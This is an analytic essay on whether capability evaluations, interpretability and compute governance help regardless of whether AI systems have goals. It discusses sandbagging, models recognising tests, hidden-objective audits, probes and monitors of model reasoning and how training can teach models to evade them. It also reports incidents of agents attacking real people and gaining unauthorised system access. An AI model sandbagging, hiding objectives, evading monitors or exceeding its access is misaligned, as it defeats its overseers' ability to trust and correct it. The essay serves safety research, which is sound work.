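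Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months on the network and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run by either model took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models are "Critical".

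The conditions favoured the models. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. Testers normally switch safeguards off because they want to know what the model can do without them.

### Ability and tendency

Zero Energy is a capability test, because AISI asked the models to break in and measured whether they could. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied tests in which an agent on a long task comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. Developers also look for tendencies outside fixed tests. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI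 describes monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

A capability score can be interpreted without settling whether AI has goals, because a model that breaks into a computer system does the same damage whether it is pursuing a goal or playing a role. A tendency is harder to interpret because it matters only if it carries over to untested situations, and whether it will is disputed. If a model cheats on a programming task, people who think it has goals and people who think it is playing a role can agree on how often it cheated but still disagree about whether it will cheat under a different prompt.

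### Two reasons to want the same score

If AI has no goals of its own, the main reason to test for dangerous capabilities is misuse. If a model can break into networks, some of the people with access to it can use it to do so, and they don't need much money because each attempt costs $168.

On the agentic picture, capability evaluations are useful for a different reason, which is that a misaligned system can't do what it lacks the ability to do, whatever it wants. A low score therefore implies a limit on the harm it could cause. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of reasoning, and found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also relied on the models' limited capabilities when it judged the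 risk low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, considered evidence about capabilities in assessing the risk of "rogue deployment", roughly AI agents inside a company operating outside its control.

The two reasons call for somewhat different tests. Someone worried about misuse wants to know what a person can do with the model, including a person with little skill, so the best test may compare amateurs using the model with amateurs who have only a search engine. This would reveal little about what the model could do alone. Someone worried about misalignment wants to know what the model can do by itself without its developer noticing. The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the claim that the models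 probably lack strong covert capabilities. Zero Energy can't confirm or refute a claim like that about any model, because nobody was trying to detect what the model did. Going undetected matters much more for a system trying to evade its own developer for months than for a thief, who may not mind if the victim finds out the next morning.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

A model can't fake breaking into a network that is beyond its abilities, unless it finds a flaw in the test, but it can easily fail on purpose. If it has goals, it might have a motive to do so, since a low score could get it released sooner or with fewer restrictions. Researchers call this *sandbagging*.

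A hypothetical example shows how much deliberate failure could matter. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be capable or incapable of a certain attack. A capable model that tries its best passes 95% of the time, and an incapable one always fails. If the model fails, there is about a 5% chance that it is capable. If a capable model also has a one-in-five chance of failing on purpose, that figure rises to about 19%. A pass proves the capability under both assumptions. So the result from Zero Energy for the two Astra models would stand even if they had recognised the test, but the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are weaker evidence of incapability for someone who thinks it might have been hiding its ability.

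A model has to recognise tests to fail on purpose in them but not in use, and current models often suspect that they are being tested. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The firm Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise evaluations, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

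Suspecting a test does not always change a model's behaviour, and when it does, the direction can be surprising. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. Many of the failures may therefore have come from models inferring the wrong purpose for the test.

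A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a trap that offered a tempting shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only reduced it from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers a single trap, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may also conflict less with Hsu and Arnesen's result than it first appears to, because the added line told the model what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark. Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in another task that was not built as a trap.

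These numbers could reflect a model hiding its aims from an examiner, or a model playing the role suggested by the start of its prompt. In a similar case, AISI and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew about the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

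All of this evidence concerns tendencies, and none of these experiments showed a model deliberately failing a test of dangerous capabilities. They make it more plausible that a model could pick the right moment to do so, which is one of the things a sandbagging model would need. Anthropic lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and that awareness of evaluations may be more common, than it believes.

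Sandbagging would make test scores far less reliable as a bound on what a misaligned system could do than as an estimate of misuse. A model that hides an ability from expert testers will probably hide it from most criminals too, so the low score may be about right for estimating misuse, although a determined group that spent longer on the model than the testers did could still draw the ability out. The score would be worthless as a bound on what a misaligned system could do, because the system could use the hidden ability at any time.

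Models can also underperform without planning to, so elicitation matters to people who see them as non-agentic too. A model may refuse to help with a cyberattack because its training discouraged that, or it may do poorly because the prompt led it to imitate a mediocre programmer. More attempts, better tools and further training on the task should fix this, but they are less dependable if a model is trying to fail. Further training, for instance, works by rewarding success, so it has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. Testers who worry about deliberate failure may want evidence from the model's internals.

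### What a high score means outside the laboratory

Someone who expects AI to remain a tool has more reason to check high scores than low ones, because they may doubt the test's *construct validity*, meaning whether it measures what it claims to measure. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) sets out to test whether models can discover and exploit a path into an enterprise network on their own. Real companies of any size have staff and software that watch for intruders. AISI has acknowledged that its earlier ranges (simulated networks) had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The Zero Energy range had nobody watching either. Nobody knows how much harder a live security team would have made the task.

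The 12 runs were also all attempts on one network, so they are limited evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra would do on others. If the runs were independent, 12 successes are good evidence (at the 95% level) that its success rate on Zero Energy, under those conditions, is above about 78%. But a model that happened to be good at exploiting the particular weaknesses of that network would succeed every time and might still struggle with the next.

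Another outside evaluation gives a more mixed result. The security company Irregular, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, used real software and hardware for some of its challenges and sorted them by difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This confirms that the newer model is a good deal stronger. Somewhat oddly, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Each group may have too few challenges for the differences to mean much, or models may not find the same things difficult as people do. The second explanation would complicate using any threshold that refers to task difficulty.

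Even a valid test does not show how much the model adds to the danger. *Marginal risk* is the harm that a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Judging how alarming a cost of $168 is requires knowing what a competent human team would charge for the same job, and whether an attacker could get a similar result from a model that anyone can download. AISI's 2025 evaluations put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Its later measurements showed a narrower gap, though AISI warned that these did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps. If they do, a company that withholds a capability from the public gives the rest of society some months to prepare. Defenders can also use the model, for example by spending the same $168 to find holes in their own company's network.

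This comparison is less useful to someone who sees AI systems as agents. If they worry that a system will escape its developer's control, the fact that criminals already have good hacking tools does little to reassure them.

### What happens when capabilities are no longer limited

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from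 the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

People who disagree about whether AI models have goals can both accept a finding that the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe on their own. If that is true, it doesn't yet matter whether they have goals. But this argument gets weaker with each generation of models, and METR had already relied on it a year earlier.

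The same thing is happening with AI that automates research, including research on AI itself. When Anthropic assessed this risk in February 2026, its models had reached the top of the scale on most of the autonomy tests, so its judgement that they fell short rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November on the August report, accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

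Once a model is capable enough to do serious damage, a developer can call the risk low only by arguing that safeguards would stop the model or that it would not try to cause damage. Showing that safeguards would work involves further tests of whether the model can get past the monitors, and a model could deliberately underperform on those too. Showing that it would not try takes evidence about its tendencies, and researchers disagree about what produces those. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that nobody has given a good reason to expect a tool to try. Bengio and colleagues would want much stronger evidence than good behaviour in tests that the model may have recognised. Capability evaluations let the two sides postpone this argument while scores are low, but scores are probably no longer low enough for cyberattacks on networks without a security team.

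### How robust are capability evaluations?

Capability evaluations are probably beneficial whether or not AI has goals, though they have already done some harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and rethinking the design of the tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity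 incidents*, 2026).

These incidents are a reason to isolate the tests properly, whether or not AI systems have goals. A low score can also give false reassurance, which is less visible than these incidents and more of a concern if the systems do have goals.

Capability evaluations are useful whether or not AI has goals, but their priority is less certain. If AI has goals, they rank near the top as long as limited capabilities are the main reason for thinking the risk is low. Once models pass most of these tests, adding another that they will also pass is less useful, and the money is better spent on research into models' tendencies and safeguards. If AI does not have goals, a high score is still a useful warning, but a funder might prefer to spend the money on repairing vulnerable software, which protects against attackers whether or not they use AI.

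Evaluation designs are only partly robust to uncertainty about whether AI has goals, though the overlap is larger than in the invented example, where a test for concealment and a test with amateurs had nothing in common. Adding live defenders to a network like Zero Energy would be useful to both sides, since it would make the test more realistic and show whether a model can work unnoticed. The two sides would find it harder to share a threshold. If the concern is marginal risk, the threshold should rise as ordinary tools improve, so that a model stops counting as dangerous once everyone can download an equally capable one. But if the concern is a system acting against its developer, the threshold should stay where it is, because the spread of similar models doesn't make this one safer.

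## Does interpretability research pay off whether AI is a tool or an agent?

A model's answers alone may not show whether it failed a test on purpose, or whether its good behaviour would continue outside the test. Interpretability researchers look for explanations in the computation between the input and the output. An engineer who thinks talk of machine goals is confused may still want these explanations to find out why a product fails. But the engineer can accept a much less complete explanation than someone who suspects the model is hiding something.

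### How researchers read a network

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the list through a series of layers that each add something to it. Researchers call the values it computes along the way *activations*. The Anthropic paper *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) points out that researchers can record every activation, change some and run the model again. However, they don't have a dictionary that translates these numbers into meanings.

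The simplest method is the *probe*. A researcher collects labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and records the activations h at some layer for each one. The researcher then fits a small classifier that estimates the probability of the label:

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b come from the fitting and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A probe costs almost nothing to run, because the model has already computed h. Probes began as a way to find out which information was present where in a network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have since adapted them to watch for misuse and deception, often more cheaply than a second model reading the text could. A probe finds only what somebody thought to label, though, and it may latch on to something else. If the dishonest examples all concerned money and the honest ones didn't,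 it may have learned to detect talk of money.

*Sparse autoencoders* need no labels. Researchers turned to them because individual neurons, the units inside a layer that each produce one number, often seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons folds several unrelated concepts into each neuron. An autoencoder is a second network that tries to unfold them. It converts the activations h into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and rebuilds h from the list:

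f = max(0, Wh + a), ĥ = Vf + c.

Training adjusts W, V, a and c to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilding, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each feature, usually with the help of a language model that is given the passages where the feature is strongest. They test the labels by turning features up or down and checking whether the output changes as expected. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes these steps for one open model. The rebuilding is never perfect, and anything the autoencoder leaves out is not labelled.

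In *circuit tracing*, a researcher starts from an output and finds the units that contributed most to it, then the units that contributed to those, and so on back to the input. The researcher then switches units off to test whether the resulting diagram is right. Researchers usually trace circuits through autoencoder features, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons gave equally sparse descriptions and built a tracing method directly on them.

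This was part of a wider return to neurons in 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Nick Cammarata, argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to find. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. He thinks most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one pattern and added related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks arbitrary if you see only the end result. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (counting positive and negative activations separately) have one main function, and that 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on the choice of thresholds.

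In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire later switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying in a newer Qwen model, and its errors in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, from which a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" in either case. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at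 once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because someone can know what each part of a machine does without knowing how a million parts together produce a decision. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron is easy to label, a full account of how a model chose one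 token gets longer as models grow.

### The sepsis model

For someone who sees AI as a tool, the case for interpretability research starts with ordinary errors. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, causes about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment is important. Epic, which sells medical records software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model meant to detect sepsis early. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model rated the patient with sepsis as higher-risk 63% of the time, whereas chance would give 50% and Epic had claimed 76 to 83%. According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary of the results, the model missed 67% of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its popularity wasn't evidence of quality, because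 Epic had paid some hospitals up to $1 million to adopt it, according to *A.I. & Transparency* (2025), a university case study from Ethics Unwrapped.

The probable cause is that doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so a model with those orders among its inputs can score well by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect are infected. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" singles out the antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the researchers say only that they suspect some of the data encodes clinicians' suspicion, but other evidence supports this explanation. The model's performance fell when they counted only its earlier predictions, as 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* notes, and in the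 2021 study it caught just 7% of the cases that clinicians had missed. Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that hospitals using the model in other ways had cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Both sets of findings could be true, because an alert that only confirms a doctor's suspicion may still speed up treatment.

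Finding this kind of mistake is useful whether or not the model has goals. But the example supports interpretability research less than it first appears to, because researchers found the failure with outside data and its likely cause with time stamps. The model was also a form of regression, so any statistician with permission could have read its inputs and weights from a list, and outsiders mainly lacked that permission. Interpretability methods would be more useful for a language model that read the whole patient record. It would have no such list, and a phrase like "started on antibiotics" in a nurse's note could have the same effect without anyone noticing. A researcher could look for a feature that represents treatment already under way, switch it off, and see whether the warning disappears.

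People who use AI as a tool may also want to look inside a model to explain a decision to the person it affects, or to learn science from patterns it has found that nobody has described. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in "The Urgency of Interpretability" (2025) that opacity keeps AI out of financial and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could be very harmful. He also hopes that developers who could see inside a model might block all "jailbreaks", the tricks users rely on to get round its safeguards.

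Results for these uses are mixed so far. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes for detecting false answers with a simpler signal, the model's confidence in its output. Confidence did as well or better in every model above 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Attempts to correct the errors by altering activations failed in all seven models tested. The probes remained useful for flagging doubtful answers before a system writes anything. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

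"Unlearning" is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, but most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge and leave it in place. A developer who checked only the model's answers could easily miss this and publish the weights, and someone else might then recover the hidden knowledge.

### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

If an AI system is an agent with goals of its own, it may say whatever keeps its overseers satisfied, which is a reason to look inside it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model conceals. Developers often train a model against a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human rater, and such programs have quirks. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents describing these quirks, then trained it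 to exploit them whether or not users would want that, and to conceal this objective when asked. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed; it could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

The experiment showed that auditors can discover a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they would succeed. Access to the training data also helped more than it might in practice, because some of that data described the quirks the model exploited. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, its developer would have the training data, but it probably wouldn't include a document explaining what had gone wrong.

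In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They made versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions learned from conversations that showed the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every version not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

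| What the investigator could do besides chatting | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's side, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Supply the start of the model's answers, from many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Read summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

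The three best tools all work from outside the model. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind improved on chatting alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Pushing the models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator then pursued it. In a more encouraging case, a sparse autoencoder helped the investigator detect a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 by chatting alone and 15 with each of two prompting tools.

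Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late 2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues think a better investigator might get more out of the same tools. The tools have also improved. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to translate an activation into a sentence and another copy to rebuild the activation from that sentence. In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the training data. During pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the method also revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Because the training rewards sentences for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true,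 the researchers confirmed these findings by other means.

People put all of these objectives into the models on purpose. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a tool that works on implanted behaviours will also work on ones that arise naturally. Someone who holds the role-player view could add that Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama to play the part of a fictitious model called PRISM-4. But the audits are useful even if AI is not an agent, because the 14 behaviours include flattery, faked solutions to programming problems and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, which any company would want to find in its product.

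### How much of the model is enough?

The difference between treating AI as a tool and treating it as an agent appears when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a company audits fifty products, each with one ordinary defect, and detects 58% of the defects, the best rate in AuditBench. It will find about 29 and probably consider the money well spent. Now suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective. If an audit with the same detection rate and no false alarms finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 4.5%. To bring it below 0.1%, the audit would have to detect more than 99% of such objectives.

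Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the difficulty as proving a negative. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and asks whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. Cammarata estimates that he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4% of poles. In Qwen3-32B, which has about 1.6 million neurons of the relevant kind, that would be between about 65,000 and 130,000 poles. An engineer debugging a product can ignore most of these, but someone looking for concealment can't, because a hidden mechanism would escape notice there.

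One reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. A third thought it would be enough to know whether deception was common and rising or rare and falling, without a complete inventory. That goal is more attainable, but it assumes that the deception researchers can measure is representative of the rest.

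Concealment can also arise without an agent. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a probe fires, ordinary optimisation will favour any change that stops the probe firing, including one that keeps the bad behaviour and moves its traces elsewhere, without any plan by the model. Preventing misuse can also require near-complete coverage. Blocking *all* jailbreaks, as Amodei hopes to, is as strict a demand as any made on the agentic picture, because an attacker needs only one that works. The requirement for near-complete coverage therefore comes from having an adversary, or a training process that acts like one, and the non-agentic picture includes plenty of human adversaries. But that picture provides no reason to extend the requirement to every model, including those that no one is attacking.

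### The dispute over its value

Well before these experiments, critics doubted that interpretability would help with safety. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) reviewed twenty ways Nanda had suggested it might help and disagreed with most of them. He thought other methods would probably work better for any of these purposes, especially countering a deceptive model. AuditBench's averages support his view. The unlearning result and the unspoken awareness of tests are better evidence for interpretability, because prompting a model is an unreliable way to find information missing from its output.

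Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more general objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubted that anyone could compress so complex a system into an explanation a person could follow, and preferred to study large-scale patterns of activation, as a meteorologist studies fronts rather than molecules. The growing number of neurons behind each token supports their view, as does the success of probes, which look for a pattern across many activations and ignore the mechanism. But pushing activations towards honesty, a technique of the kind they recommend, came last in AuditBench, so working at the larger scale does not guarantee success either.

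Amodei was much more hopeful, and in his 2025 essay he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models through interpretability by 2027. The usual argument for such hopes is that a clever enough system could fake its outward behaviour perfectly but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda used to accept this, but he now thinks interpretability can't meet the standard applied here to behavioural tests either, because its tools make errors and miss things even when no model is trying to evade them. (He first presented his post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable path, but corrected that description because Amodei's essay doesn't go that far.) He expects neither approach to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence without a breakthrough, which might come from AI systems doing the research themselves.

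Nanda's alternative is to combine several imperfect checks, and its value depends on whether they fail in different cases. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses one bad action in ten, and a probe does too. The probe adds nothing if it misses the same actions as the monitor, but if their misses are independent, only one bad action in a hundred gets past both.

Google DeepMind's team reorganised its work along these lines. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems on which the team could measure its progress. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude model, where adding a vector to the activations had worked better than more complex methods. He told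 the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes".

A year later Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a substantial shift from fully explaining how models work to research that could affect safety within about 18 months. He doesn't present this as a retreat, and part of his reasoning counts against Segerie and Nanda. In 2025 Nanda regarded reading a model's written reasoning as the easier gain. The case for studying models' internals has since become stronger, partly because written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

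### What one programme can share

Investigating incidents is the most obvious use of interpretability research that applies whether AI is a tool or an agent. After a Claude model has attacked a real computer system, Lindsey's team tries to establish what the model represented at the time and what in its circumstances led to the action. The cause might be a misleading prompt, a habit left by training or a goal, so investigators need not decide beforehand whether the model is a tool or an agent. Research on cheating is similarly useful. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks, and probes that detect it at scale with little compute. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has an interest in the result, but the probes could help both a customer who wants honest software and a researcher who fears scheming.

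Interpretability research therefore probably helps on either picture, though an audit that finds nothing can do harm if it leads a company to deploy a model it would otherwise have held back. How much priority the research deserves depends more on which picture is right. On the non-agentic picture, it competes with outside validation and legal access to proprietary models, which are available now and would have been enough in the sepsis case. On the agentic picture, it deserves higher priority, especially as models' written reasoning becomes less informative, even if Nanda is right that interpretability will never give near-certainty. A funder who holds the agentic picture should also pay for methods of searching for problems nobody has thought to label, which a hospital with a list of known errors hardly needs.

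The two sides also have reason to use the same probe differently. A company that wants fewer errors will be tempted to train its model against a probe that detects them, and will be satisfied if the error rate in use falls. Someone worried about concealment would keep at least some probes out of training, and accept a somewhat worse product, to preserve a check the model had not learned to pass.

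## Is compute governance indifferent to whether AI systems have goals?

Evaluations and interpretability need a model to examine, but compute governance starts earlier, with the chips and data centres a developer needs to build one. An official can count chips without deciding whether the systems trained on them will have goals. This makes compute governance look like the most neutral of the six kinds of work, which is nearly right for rules that require companies to report what they are doing, but much less so for rules about who may have the chips.

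### Why chips are a lever

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the case for governing computing power, or "compute", that most later proposals build on. They give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs: data, algorithms and skilled people.

Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes how the research group Epoch AI tracks their construction using satellite images and permits. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA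 encryption method in the 1970s. Officials can measure compute by counting chips and checking their speed. Finally, few companies supply compute. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and when Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip.

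Governments could use these properties to see who is building what, steer computing power towards some uses and away from others, or enforce rules. The 19 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, disagree a good deal about which of these would be desirable. They also concede that a satellite can find a data centre but can't show what runs inside it.

### Thresholds and the arithmetic behind them

The lightest instrument is a reporting threshold, a line above which a developer owes the authorities information or extra tests. Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* describes compute as a proxy for deciding which systems need more scrutiny before release. A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model with a rule of thumb:

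training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token of training text, the network performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Take a model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, close to the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024:

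6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | This model | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Above | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Below | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Below | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Below | Signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |

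In the EU, the developer would have to notify the European Commission and then assess and reduce "systemic" risks, although it could argue that its model poses none. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would quadruple the compute to 1.44 × 10²⁶, which also exceeds the American thresholds. The developer can do this calculation without any view on whether the model has goals. It needs one only afterwards, when it decides what to test for and faces the differences between misuse and misalignment tests that complicate capability evaluations.

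### Export controls, customer checks and chip location

Export controls go further because they keep chips away from some buyers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, to varying degrees, since October 2022. A January 2025 rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

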